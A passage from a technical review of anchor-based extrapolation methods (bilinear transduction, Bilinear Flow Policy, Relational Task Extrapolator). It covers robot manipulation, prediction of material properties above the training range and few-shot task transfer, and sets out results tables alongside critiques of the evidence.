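- **Reaching.** A robot arm moves its gripper to a target. The training targets lay on one side of the workspace and the test targets on the other.
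- **Pushing.** The arm pushes an object to a target, again with the sides switched for the test.
- **Striking.** A sliding brush hits a ball so that it rolls to a fixed spot. Training balls had masses of 60 to 130 and test balls 5 to 15, so even the heaviest test ball had only a quarter of the mass of the lightest training ball.
- **Relocating.** A simulated hand with 30 controls picks up a ball and carries it to a target in a new quarter of the workspace.

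The table gives the average distance between the predicted or final position and the correct one, outside the training region. Each figure is an average over several network sizes.

| Task | Expert | Linear model | Ordinary network | Anchors without product form | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | – | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
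| Pushing | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking | 0.105 | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Relocating | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Without the product form, anchors clearly helped only in the pushing task, and in the relocating task they did worse than an ordinary network. With the product form, the pushing error fell almost to the expert's level. The method also came fairly close to the expert in the striking task, which most resembles the laboratory's problem because the policy has to adjust to masses outside its range.

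Reaching didn't need anchors, because a linear model did equally well. The gripper has to move roughly in proportion to its displacement from the target, which is a linear rule. Simpler models were also enough for parts of the grasping problem. In a separate test that varied either the objects' rotation or their size, but not both, a linear model matched or beat bilinear transduction on new rotations of all three objects, and an ordinary network matched bilinear transduction on new sizes. A likely reason is that the inputs include an object's centre and main axes, and for an object of fixed size the grasping point is a fixed linear combination of these. If the size also varies, the model has to multiply by it, which a linear model can't do.

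On the relocating task, the method extrapolated better than the methods it was compared with, but still poorly. Its error of 0.147 was more than four times the expert's and about half the width of the target region. With one fixed network size and three training runs, the error was 0.047 on familiar targets and 0.198 on new ones.

Bilinear transduction's advantage also depended on how the networks processed their inputs. When Netanyahu and colleagues put a layer of sine functions in front of every model, as they had in their tests on simple functions, bilinear transduction still had clearly lower error than the other models in pushing. But in striking, its error rose to 0.256, compared with 0.134 for a model using anchors without the product form and 0.151 for an ordinary network. It also no longer had an advantage in relocating.

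In reaching, pushing and relocating, the test targets extended one full width of the training region beyond its edge, which is the farthest that differences seen in training can reach. An average over all the test targets therefore combines targets just outside the training region with targets that have almost no suitable anchors.

### Keeping anchors close

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, without trying anything out. When it is later put to use, it may enter states that the record doesn't cover. Song, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Compositional Conservatism*, applied anchors to this problem. Their policy needs a new anchor for every state, and comparing each state with the whole dataset would take too long, so they train a second policy to find anchors:

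1. Start from a recorded state. Use a learned model of the robot's dynamics, run backwards, to imagine a path that leads away from the data.
2. Train the anchor-seeking policy to retrace such paths towards the data.
3. In use, imagine following this policy for one to three steps from the current state. The end point is the anchor.

The anchor is therefore an imagined state near the data instead of a stored example, and the difference is never more than a few steps of movement.

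Song and colleagues added this approach to four existing algorithms and tested them on simulated running and hopping robots. Average scores rose for all four, by between 0.3 and 4.2 points on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Scores improved in 29 of the 45 combinations of algorithm and task. For two of the algorithms, the researchers also retuned two settings for each task, which may account for part of the gain.

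How anchors were chosen mattered more than whether they were used. One of the four algorithms averaged 61.6 on its own and 64.0 with the anchor-seeking policy. When Song and colleagues replaced that policy with the matching rule from 2023, the average fell to 48.4. However, to keep computing time equal, they limited the matching rule to 30 candidate anchors at a time, which severely handicapped it.

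These results provide little evidence about extrapolation to new goals, because the benchmark has no unseen goals. The theorem on bilinear predictors also doesn't cover these networks, which process the inner product through further layers, so the final prediction need not have a low rank.

The retrieval policies that Pfeifer and colleagues proposed in 2026 also keep differences small, by averaging predictions from the most similar demonstrated situations. They report gains of 15 to 46% over standard imitation learning. They attribute these gains to averaging making the policy smoother, since two similar situations draw on mostly the same demonstrated situations and so their averaged predictions can't differ wildly. For a simplified version that ignores the differences, they prove that averaging has nearly the same effect as penalising the policy during training for choosing different actions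 in similar situations. Smoothness helps a robot that has drifted slightly off course, but it doesn't determine how to reach a goal on the other side of the table, where even the most similar demonstrated situations are far away.

### When more than one action is right

Bilinear transduction predicts a single action for each situation. But human demonstrators may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a model that minimizes squared error learns the average of the two, which leads into the obstacle. Bilinear Flow Policy, which Jung and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead learns the distribution of the expert's actions and tries to extend it to new goals.

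It builds on flow matching, a standard way to train generative models. The policy starts with random numbers and turns them into an action over ten small steps. At each step, a network gives the direction and speed in which the numbers should move. Different random starts can end in different actions, so some runs go left and others right. Jung and colleagues make this velocity bilinear. If a is the partly formed action and τ the progress from 0 to 1, the k-th component of the velocity is

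v_k = ⟨f_k(difference; a, τ), g_k(anchor; a, τ)⟩

The first test of Bilinear Flow Policy used three artificial problems in which each input has two equally likely labels, plus noise. Training inputs ran from 20 to 29 and test inputs from 29 to 35. The error measures how far the generated distribution is from the true one, as a multiple of the gap between the two labels. Outside the training range, the error averaged 0.32 for Bilinear Flow Policy, 0.51 for an ordinary flow model and 0.76 for bilinear transduction, which can't represent two labels at once. Most of the improvement over the ordinary flow model came from one of the three problems. On another, the two flow models' errors were 0.21 and 0.25.

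#### Learning which demonstration to use

The 2023 method compared a robot's state with an anchor, the state at the same time step of a demonstration. If the robot is slower than the demonstrator, it may still be reaching for a mug when the mug is already in the air in the anchor. Jung and colleagues saw this happen on a real robot. After it fell behind, the difference between its state and the anchor became unfamiliar, and the robot froze.

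Their policy compares situations from the same phase of the task, such as grasping or lifting, and a simple hand-written rule identifies the phase. Within that phase, a scoring network trained on held-out errors, as described earlier, rates the candidate anchors. The main network trains alongside it and learns mostly from anchors with high scores. A penalty stops the scoring network from relying on just a few candidates. For a new goal, the policy first finds the demonstration whose goal differs from the new one in the way most similar to differences seen in training. The scoring network then chooses a moment within that demonstration.

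#### What the extended bound requires

Jung and colleagues extended the theorem on bilinear predictors to distributions of actions. If its conditions hold,

error on unseen goals ≤ e^(2L+1) · κ_C · Γ × training error

Γ is the factor from the original theorem. L limits how fast the velocity can change as the partly formed action changes, which matters because small errors early in the process may grow later. κ_C limits how much more often any partly formed action can occur at test time than in training. With L = 1, the first term is about 20. If Γ is 25,600, as in the earlier example, the whole factor exceeds half a million even when κ_C is 1. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but can't predict a robot's actual error.

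One of its conditions is that the velocity has a low rank for every partly formed action. Jung and colleagues prove that this holds if the expert's average action has a low rank and the expert's actions follow a single bell curve. A single bell curve fits tasks with only one right action, where the flow model is least needed. With two right actions, the velocity also depends on which one the partly formed action is closer to, and their result doesn't apply.

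The other condition is that κ_C is finite. As τ approaches 1, the partly formed action becomes the action itself, so the expert's actions must lie within the range of the training actions, even for new goals. On the real robots, each action specified an absolute gripper position. Many positions above a target in a new region probably lie outside the training range, in which case the bound doesn't cover those tests.

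### Success on unseen goals

Jung and colleagues compared six methods on five simulated tasks: pushing a cube, relocating a ball and turning a pen with a dexterous hand, stacking cubes, and picking up a cube. Two of the tasks came in two versions, one with a fixed starting position and one with a varied one. For each of the seven settings they had between 100 and 250 demonstrations, trained every method three times, and tested each trained policy on 100 unseen goals. Here are the average success rates, with either camera images or the simulator's exact coordinates as input:

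| Method | Camera images | Exact coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 79% | 96% |
| Bilinear transduction | 58% | 86% |
| Flow policy with built-in symmetry | 42% | 78% |
| Standard flow policy | 30% | 43% |
| Difference-aware retrieval | 28% | 36% |
| Latent analogies | 6% | 34% |

With camera input, the standard flow policy succeeded 91% of the time on familiar goals and Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded 97% of the time, so the large gap between them appears only on new goals.

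The retrieval policy did no better than a standard policy on new goals, which fits the view that it smooths predictions without extending them. Jung and colleagues had adapted the policy to flow matching, so their version differs somewhat from the one Pfeifer and colleagues tested.

The last row is a method from *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies* (2026), by Kim, Kim and colleagues. It replaces subtraction with a learned measure of difference, based on how many steps separate two situations. One policy predicts this difference, or "analogy," and another turns it into actions. The method's low score is weak evidence against the idea, because it was designed for offline reinforcement learning and, with cameras, its success rate in one task was only 11% even on familiar goals.

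Bilinear Flow Policy failed on 4% of unseen goals when it had exact coordinates, compared with 21% when it used cameras. In the relocating task with a varied starting position, it succeeded 100% of the time with coordinates and 54% with images. Most of its remaining failures in simulation therefore come from turning images into useful differences, because the extrapolation rule worked well when the differences were exact.

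#### Two tasks on a real arm

Jung and colleagues also tested three of the methods on a robot arm with two cameras. In one task, the arm had to put a mug on a plate that was outside the region covered by the 127 demonstrations. In the other, it had to insert a pipette into a test tube in a rack of 32 holes. The 133 demonstrations covered ten of the holes, and the test used the other 22.

| Method | Mug (100 trials) | Pipette (110 trials) | Average |
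|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Bilinear transduction | 45% | 34% | 39% |
| Standard flow policy | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Both anchor-based methods clearly beat the standard policy, but it is less certain which of the two is better. Each success rate has a standard error of about five points, so the six-point difference between them on the mug task could easily be chance. The 16-point difference on the pipette task is more convincing, but each method's results come from a single training run. On familiar goals, bilinear transduction succeeded in all 80 trials, slightly more often than the newer method.

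The standard policy often failed before the goal mattered, missing the mug or pipette even though it was where it had always been in training. The network took the goal as an input, and an unfamiliar goal apparently made predictions worse even when they should not have depended on it. Bilinear Flow Policy failed more often on the mug task when the plate was further from the training region.

### What produced the gain

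Good image features can't explain the result by themselves. Bilinear Flow Policy did much better on unseen goals with a fixed image network, R3M, than with one that learned from the demonstrations. DINOv3, another fixed network, worked as well as R3M. But the standard flow policy did worse with R3M, with 30% success compared with 37% without it. The fixed features thus help because Bilinear Flow Policy subtracts them. A network that learns only from the demonstrations never sees the robot working in the new region, so nothing ensures that a difference between features means the same there as it did in training.

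Subtracting learned features was difficult even on familiar goals. There, Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded 99% of the time with R3M and 59% without it.

Anchor choice had a smaller effect. Success on unseen goals was 81% when the choice was learned, 67% when the policy matched time steps (the 2023 approach) and 66% when anchors were chosen at random.

Jung and colleagues tested whether the product form helps only by making the network too simple to overfit. They replaced the basic network with a transformer, a more powerful architecture, which should have shrunk the advantage if simplicity were the cause. The advantage grew, with success on unseen goals rising from 59% to 69% for Bilinear Flow Policy and falling from 30% to 20% for the standard policy.

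Raising the number of outputs in the inner product from 32 to 128 and 512 made little difference. This is reassuring for users but doesn't fit the theory well, because a limit of 512 products restricts the predictor much less than a limit of 32. An explicit cap on rank is therefore probably not why the method works. Training may find low-rank solutions without a cap, or separating the anchor from the difference may matter more than the number of products.

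Not having to specify a rule is an advantage, because the success of the policy with built-in symmetry depended on how it was set up. In the relocating task, a different choice of symmetry cut its success rate on unseen goals from 26% to 6%. In the pushing task, moving the camera directly overhead raised that rate from 59% to 80%. Success on familiar goals didn't reliably show which choice would work better on unseen ones.

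### Can a user tell in advance when it will fail?

Without demonstrations for the new goals, a user can't measure errors on them directly. Jung and colleagues propose two substitutes, which follow from the conditions of their theorem.

The loss on held-out demonstrations with familiar goals helps to choose among trained policies. In a comparison of 180 saved versions of policies, each was ranked only against others for the same task and type of input. The fifth with the highest held-out loss ranked, on average, about 48 percentile points worse for error on unseen goals than the fifth with the lowest. The gap would have been 80 points if the two rankings agreed perfectly and zero if they were unrelated, so held-out loss is a useful but far from exact guide. For the standard flow policy, a lower held-out loss didn't consistently go with a lower error on unseen goals.

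The other substitute, coverage, is scored for a single situation. The user collects 20,000 differences between training situations and their anchors, then scores how deep within this collection the new situation's difference from its anchor lies. In tests on 42 trained policies, errors were higher in the fifth of situations with the lowest coverage than in the fifth with the highest. A robot could use such a score to decline goals that would require an unfamiliar difference.

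However, neither test measured whether a robot failed. Jung and colleagues recorded eight expert demonstrations per task with unseen goals and calculated how well each policy predicted the expert's actions. A policy acting on its own leaves the expert's path as soon as it makes a mistake, and a small error while grasping can matter more than a large one in free movement. Both substitutes can also only rank goals by risk, and don't give a level of coverage above which a robot is likely to succeed.

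They can also miss changes that occur only in the new region. If a table slopes only on its far side, for example, the held-out loss stays low because the demonstrations include no data from there. Coverage can stay high as well, since each difference may be familiar on its own.

### How far the evidence reaches

In all the tests by Jung and colleagues, the policy received its goal as a short list of numbers, such as a position or an angle. Subtracting one position from another gives a meaningful result wherever the two lie. On the real robot, separate vision systems first calculated the plate's coordinates. Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or language to future work. There is no obvious way to subtract "set the table" from "tidy the table" and get a difference that a policy could reuse elsewhere.

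Much of the favourable evidence also comes from connected researchers. Abhishek Gupta co-authored the 2023 paper, the theory by Simchowitz and colleagues, and the work on retrieval policies and Bilinear Flow Policy. This isn't a flaw in itself, and the newer papers do test their methods against the older ones. But the developers of Bilinear Flow Policy implemented and tuned all the methods in their comparison. Song and colleagues, a separate group, found smaller gains on a different problem.

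Finally, the real-world evidence amounts to two tasks on one arm, where the best method failed on about half of the unseen goals.

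## Can it predict material properties above the training range?

Chemists looking for a record-breaking material often screen databases of compositions whose properties nobody has measured or calculated. To find the best candidates, a model has to extrapolate in outputs, predicting values above all its training labels, whether or not the inputs are also new.

*Known Unknowns*, by Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, uses bilinear transduction to predict material properties above the training range. The method is transductive only in the sense that it predicts from an anchor and a difference. An earlier version of the paper appeared at a machine-learning workshop in 2024.

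### Holding out the highest values

The study covers 12 prediction tasks on solids and four on molecules. In each task, Segal and colleagues held out the 5% of examples with the highest property values. The inputs are numbers calculated from the chemical formula alone for solids, and a standard list of chemical descriptors for molecules.

Kauwe and colleagues had run a similar test in 2020, holding out the top 1% of values for six properties. According to *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022), they found that extrapolation was possible, but classifying materials as exceptional or ordinary worked better than predicting their values. Segal and colleagues took six of their tasks from the 2020 study, along with its strongest method, ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its weights small).

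Removing the highest labels from the training data can make a model predict too low, even for familiar inputs. Suppose the laboratory's 20-gram objects slide between 30 and 34 centimetres, depending on their shape, which the model doesn't know. If the laboratory removes every slide above 32 centimetres, the remaining ones average 31 instead of 32, so a model fitted to them predicts too short a slide for 20-gram objects. The same can happen when a model predicts a material's properties from its chemical formula, which leaves out information such as how the atoms are arranged.

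Segal and colleagues also changed the 2023 training procedure so that the anchor always has a lower property value than the material whose value the model is learning to predict.

### From BiHoPd to B₄ReU

One held-out compound is B₄ReU, which contains boron, rhenium and uranium. Its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, is above the training range. As its anchor, the algorithm chose BiHoPd, a compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium. The two have no element in common, but the training data contain a very similar pair:

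| | Anchor | Material to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Training pair | BiDyPd | B₄ReTh |
| Test pair | BiHoPd | B₄ReU |

The two anchors differ only in that holmium replaces dysprosium, its neighbour in the periodic table. The other two compounds differ only in that uranium replaces thorium, two places away. The model has therefore learned from a difference between compounds almost identical to the one it must use for this prediction.

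In other cases the step is small. To predict the shear modulus (resistance to changing shape) of NOs, the algorithm started from NIr, which has iridium in place of osmium. The matching training pair also swaps one metal for its neighbour in the periodic table.

The choice of anchor makes sense in these examples, but they don't show that the anchor improved the prediction. B₄ReTh was in the training data, so an ordinary model could also have used its resemblance to B₄ReU.

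### Gains and non-gains

Segal and colleagues compared bilinear transduction with three other methods on each task. They measured each method's average error on held-out materials and the share of these materials that it correctly placed above the training range.

A third measure shows how well each method picks out the best candidates from a test set that is half held-out materials and half ordinary ones. Each method selects the 30% with the highest predicted values, and its score is the share of these that belong to the true top 30%. An ordinary material selected by mistake counts 19 times, because ordinary materials outnumber exceptional ones 19 to 1 in the full data. If nine of ten selections are right and the tenth is an ordinary material, the score is 9/(9 + 19), or 0.32.

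The table shows nine of the 16 tasks. The first figure in each cell is for bilinear transduction and the second is for the best other method on that measure.

| Property | Examples | Average error | Placed above range | Top-candidate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (AFLOW database) | 2,740 | 47.4 / 59.3 GPa | 34% / 20% | 0.40 / 0.30 |
| Bulk modulus (Materials Project database) | 6,307 | 45.8 / 57.8 GPa | 50% / 31% | 0.60 / 0.22 |
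| Shear modulus (Materials Project) | 6,184 | 63.2 / 65.3 GPa | 8% / 0.3% | 0.53 / 0.28 |
| Band gap (AFLOW) | 14,123 | 1.51 / 1.47 eV | 13% / 3% | 0.22 / 0.16 |
| Thermal conductivity (AFLOW, log scale) | 2,734 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 13% / 9% | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| Elastic anisotropy (Materials Project) | 6,331 | 59.8 / 60.0 | 0.6% / 0% | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| Yield strength of steels | 312 | 591 / 731 MPa | 0% / 0% | 0.67 / 0.00 |
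| Hydration free energy (Freesolv) | 643 | 0.08 / 0.42 | 78% / 6% | 0.83 / 0.50 |
| Solubility (ESOL) | 1,128 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 27% / 36% | 0.16 / 0.17 |

Bilinear transduction had the lowest error on 14 of the 16 tasks, but on four of those its lead was no larger than the standard error of its own result. It did not improve the top-candidate score on six tasks. Segal and colleagues report that, overall, it tripled the share of exceptional solids correctly identified, but on nine of the 12 solids tasks it placed fewer than one in five held-out materials above the training range.

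The most striking results come from the smallest datasets, where 5% is about 32 of the 643 molecules and 16 of the 312 steels. With 16 held-out steels and as many ordinary ones, each method selects only nine or ten. A method scores 0.67 if six of its nine selections are right and the other three are also held-out steels. If even one of the nine had been an ordinary steel, the score would have been below 0.3. The other methods' scores of zero are also odd, since choosing nine steels at random would get two or three right on average.

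The reported errors for the six AFLOW tasks may also be slightly too low. Segal and colleagues tried various network sizes and reported the lowest error on the held-out materials, though they say the results varied little with network size.

### Does training on upward steps inflate the predictions?

Because every training pair goes from a lower value to a higher one, the model might learn to predict high values for any material. Suppose the training labels are spread evenly from 0 to 300 GPa. An ordinary model that learned nothing from its inputs would predict the average, 150 GPa. A model trained on upward pairs is always trained to predict the larger of two labels, so if it learned nothing from its inputs, it would predict the average of those larger labels, 200 GPa. For a held-out material at 330 GPa, the error would fall from 180 to 130 GPa, although the second model has learned no more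 about materials than the first and its prediction is still inside the training range.

A method can reduce error without extrapolating. On the steels, bilinear transduction cut the average error from 731 to 591 MPa, but none of its predictions for the held-out steels were above the training range.

This effect can't explain everything, because no average of training labels exceeds the largest of them, yet on Freesolv the method predicted values above the training range for 78% of the held-out molecules. The top-candidate scores are also evidence of another cause, since raising every prediction by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. But using upward pairs also concentrates training on the top of the range, which alone might improve the ranking there. With 1,000 training materials, the highest-valued one is the prediction target in 999 pairs and the lowest in none.

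No experiment in the study separates these explanations. Segal and colleagues describe two of the comparison methods for molecules, a random forest and an ordinary network, as ablations (versions of a method with a component removed) because they use the same descriptors. But both methods lack anchors, the product form and upward pairs, so they don't isolate the effect of any one of these. It would help to train bilinear transduction on all pairs, and to train an ordinary network that gives high-valued materials the same extra weight.

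Upward training could also cause errors on ordinary materials. The model was trained only on steps from an anchor to a material with a higher value. Every held-out material requires such a step, but an ordinary candidate may have a lower value than its anchor. On ordinary solids, bilinear transduction had a larger error than CrabNet, a leading network for predicting properties from composition, on all 12 tasks. For AFLOW bulk modulus, its error was 13.1 GPa, compared with 8.0 GPa for CrabNet. Upward training may not be the cause, because the two methods use different descriptors and the other two methods were also less accurate than CrabNet. The study gives only absolute errors, not the average signed errors that would show whether the predictions were systematically too high.

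Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of the theorem on bilinear predictors "may not fully apply" when the outputs rather than the inputs are new. The theorem concerns a table with a single missing block, but removing the highest labels can leave gaps throughout the table, and training only on upward pairs removes many more entries.

### When new materials are not really new

Segal and colleagues held out property values partly because many tests on "new" materials turn out to be interpolation. Their evidence comes from *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), in which Li, Rubungo and colleagues created more than 700 tests by removing, for instance, every material that contains a certain element or has a certain crystal symmetry.

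Most of the tests were surprisingly easy. Li and colleagues scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. When they removed one element at a time from the Materials Project data, a graph network predicted the formation energies of that element's compounds with an R² above 0.95 in 85% of cases. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%.

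To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped the materials by the features the models used and checked whether training data surrounded the test materials. Other researchers had trained large models only on structures with fewer than five elements and presented their success on structures with five or more as a new ability. In this analysis, 92% of those larger structures lay within the region the training data covered. The map has only two dimensions, so it can hide differences between materials, but it helped predict where models failed. When models were trained on another database without its oxygen compounds, 87% of those compounds fell outside the covered region, and R² for them was close to zero.

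More data didn't improve predictions in the hard cases. When Li and colleagues removed all hydrogen compounds from the training set and increased its size from 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The predictions were systematically too high, but a model with this bias can still rank materials usefully. In one test with oxygen compounds removed from training, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.9.

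Superconductors are an even clearer example of failure on new inputs. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (2026) reports predictions of the temperature below which a material superconducts. For cuprates, a family of copper oxides, R² was 0.78 when the training data included other cuprates and −10.2 when they included none. The cuprates form a tight cluster far from nearly all other superconductors, so the remaining data contain nothing similar. An anchor-based method would face the same difficulty, because no training pair would show how the temperature changes between other superconductors and cuprates.

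Benchmarks that hold out kinds of material therefore test something different from *Known Unknowns*. Tan (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested 12 graph networks on 1,375 tasks, most of them split by structure, and found that no single network was best on every task.

### Other methods above the training range

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested output extrapolation on a larger scale, with 12 models and ten molecular properties. They held out roughly the 10% of molecules with the rarest values, usually the very high and very low ones. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on these molecules as on ordinary ones. Most models that failed still distinguished extreme molecules from ordinary ones, but their predictions stayed close to the training range.

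Some models predicted density and heat capacity almost as well outside the training range as inside it, but none did well on properties that depend on the behaviour of electrons, such as the dipole moment. Models that used the three-dimensional positions of atoms generally did better than those that read a molecule as a string of text. Antoniuk and colleagues discuss bilinear transduction but didn't test it, because it requires a list of descriptors and they were comparing existing deep-learning models. The other benchmarks here also leave it out, so the evidence that it works on materials still comes from a team that includes its inventors.

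An inductive method has also produced large gains. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) froze three graph networks pretrained on a large collection of atomic structures and trained only a simple regression model on their features. In the hardest test, they trained on alloys in a 2018 database and tested on alloys added to it by 2021. The training energies reached 1.575 eV per atom and the test energies 4.416. Above the training range, the typical error was 0.88 eV per atom, compared with 2.78 for a single graph network trained further on the task. The regression model's error was 2.26 when it used hand-made descriptors instead of the frozen features, so most of the gain came from the features.

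The method was less accurate for compounds whose basic structure was graphite or an yttrium oxide when the training data included no others of that kind. Sugiura and Mizoguchi attribute this to graphite's unusual electronic structure and to the scarcity of yttrium in their data.

In *BOOM*, pretraining on large collections of molecules written as text improved three models by 12 to 35% on ordinary molecules but hardly at all on extreme ones. These models take text as input rather than atomic structures, and they learned little about energies from pretraining. In a separate experiment, pretraining on one molecular property improved extrapolation to another only if the two were closely related.

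Adding a few extreme molecules to the training data was more reliable. It improved predictions for other extreme molecules on seven of the eight properties that Antoniuk and colleagues tested, although the model then didn't have to extrapolate as far.

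## Can these methods carry a model to new kinds of task?

In most of the tests so far, a single rule linked inputs to labels, and the test inputs or labels lay outside the training range. The rule itself can also be new. Suppose the laboratory has measured how far objects slide on steel, glass and wood, and then covers its track with carpet, which is rougher than all three. Each surface is a separate task, with its own curve of distance against mass. The objects still weigh 20 to 40 grams, but the curve for carpet lies outside the range of the training curves.

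A learner usually gets a few labelled examples of a new task, such as three trials of sliding an object on carpet. In batch transduction it gets only unlabelled inputs from the new task, and it can't tell from these alone which of several possible rules is right.

If the learner succeeds, it may have gained a new ability, or it may only have made better use of one it already had. The second explanation is more likely if the original model could have solved the task with a better prompt or more attempts, or if its training already contained every step the task needs.

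### From an anchor example to an anchor task

Ousherovitch and Wang apply anchor-based prediction to whole tasks. Their Relational Task Extrapolator, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats a new task as a transformation of a familiar one, called the anchor task. The method is transductive only in the sense that it relates new tasks to anchors, which is a borrowed use of the term.

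Suppose every object slides half as far on wood as on glass. The learner can then try "wood, halved" as a description of carpet. If a 20-gram object slides 32 centimetres on wood and 16 on carpet, the description fits, and a 40-gram object that slides 8 centimetres on wood should slide 4 on carpet. Wood and halving both occur in training, but never together, so carpet is an out-of-combination task.

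The method trains a network Ψ on pairs of known tasks. Ψ takes a query x, the anchor task's output for x and a description φ of the transformation, and predicts the other task's output:

prediction = Ψ(x, f_anchor(x), φ)

For a new task, the system looks for the anchor and transformation that minimize the total error on the labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, Ψ(xᵢ, f_anchor(xᵢ), φ))

It then uses that pair for all further queries.

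The search method depends on the kind of task. If tasks differ in a continuous quantity, such as roughness, the system briefly trains a small network on each task's examples and turns the result into a short list of numbers that describes the task. The anchor is the training task whose list is nearest to the new task's list, and φ is the difference between the two lists. If tasks differ in discrete steps, the system tests many candidate pairs against the examples.

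Ousherovitch and Wang also adapt the error bound for bilinear transduction to tasks. The bound's proof relies on a low-rank predictor, but Ψ is an ordinary network or a language model, with no constraint on its rank.

#### Results on longer and recombined tasks

Four of the tests involved discrete steps. In the table, the "oracle" is a version that receives the correct anchor and transformation, so it doesn't have to search.

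| New task | Measure | Without anchors | Relational Task Extrapolator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of degree nine, after lower degrees | Squared error | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| New compositions of familiar functions | Squared error | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Parity of six bits, after two to five | Accuracy | 53% | 66% | 100% |
| New pairs of string operations | Accuracy | 20% | 45% | 76% |

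The method beat the ordinary approach in every test, but the oracle did much better, so finding the right pair is a large part of the problem.

The parity test shows this most clearly. Each input is a string of eight bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in six particular positions is odd. The model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, can get this label by taking the parity of five of the positions and flipping it if the sixth bit is 1. The oracle only has to make that flip, and it is always right. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so choosing a wrong pair is no better than guessing. The method would score 66% if it found a correct pair for nine of the 28 test tasks and guessed on the other 19.

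For the string test, Ousherovitch and Wang wrote 33 simple operations, such as reversing a word or removing its vowels. Reversing "orange" and then removing its vowels gives "gnr". They held out a fifth of the ordered pairs of operations and gave the model three examples of each held-out pair. Step-by-step reasoning with a vote over 16 attempts raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 30%, compared with 45% for the extrapolator.

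The comparison is not quite even, because the extrapolator's prompt also shows what each candidate operation does to the example words, which the system finds by running the operations. The system could also run all 1,089 ordered pairs of operations on the three examples and keep those that fit, without a language model. The test is therefore better evidence of how well a language model can use known parts than of whether the puzzles are hard.

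#### What the anchor and the transformation contribute

The gains were sometimes much larger when the change was continuous. For quadratic curves, the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 in training and from 2.5 to 3.5 in testing. The average squared error was about 120,000 for an inductive network and 733 for the extrapolator, or typical errors of 346 and 27. On four other families of curves, the squared error fell by 36% to 90%.

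The learned transformation explains little of the gain on quadratics. In a separate comparison, the error was 1,097 with the transformation and 1,159 when the researchers hid it from the network, a difference well within the margin of error. Randomly chosen anchors gave an error of only 1,323. The network also receives labelled examples of the new curve and the values of two anchor curves, so it can probably estimate from these how far the new curve lies beyond the old ones. Three exact points determine a quadratic, so a user who knew the curve was quadratic would need no anchors.

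The anchor also mattered most for degree-nine polynomials. Random anchors did worse than no anchors, while hiding the transformation raised the extrapolator's error only from 0.73 to 0.81.

On new compositions, the system outperformed the inductive network only when it checked candidates against the labelled examples. With this check, its error was 0.58, compared with the network's 0.65. When it skipped the check and used its first guess, its error was 0.68.

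Ousherovitch and Wang also tried to reach more distant tasks by applying several small transformations in a row, but errors accumulated with the number of steps. For cubic curves, the error rose from 1.5 after one step to 4.8 after three and 32 after four. The inductive network did worse at each of these distances, with errors of 2.9, 26 and 109.

#### The need for known relations

When tasks differ in discrete steps, the method must be given the relations between them during training, for instance that one string task is another followed by a reversal. Ousherovitch and Wang consider this a strong requirement and tried to relax it. In one version, they first trained the model on the single operations. It then inferred how the training tasks were related by selecting the relations that made the answers easiest to predict, and reached 41% accuracy on new string tasks. In another version, they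 gave the model a quarter of the relations, and it reached 42%. Both results are close to the 45% it reached when given all the relations.

A new task must also be reachable by applying a known transformation to a known task. If carpet slowed objects in a way unlike any difference between steel, glass and wood, no pair in the library would describe it. The extrapolator thus makes better use of known tasks and transformations by choosing which to combine based on the examples, but it doesn't learn a new kind of transformation from those examples.

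### When examples in the prompt are not enough

Large language models can often learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) write in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* that it works well for tasks related to a model's pretraining, or for simple variations and combinations of those tasks, but often fails on tasks with a new structure.

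Their main evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles devised by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. An 8-billion-parameter Meta Llama model solved only 18.3% of the 400 public validation puzzles, even after training on many artificial puzzles of the same kind.

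Ousherovitch and Wang cite similar failures, including a model that predicted planetary paths accurately but could not apply Newtonian mechanics to new physics problems. All this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and results from newer models have overturned part of it.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Akyürek and colleagues improved the Llama model with test-time training, which here means updating it on a puzzle's labelled examples before it answers:

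1. Hide the answer to one example and treat the remaining examples as the prompt. Repeat this for each example, so that four examples give four practice problems.
2. Make more practice problems by changing the order of the examples and by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on these problems, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
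4. Solve several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, undo the changes, and choose the final answers by voting.
5. Use a new adapter for the next puzzle.

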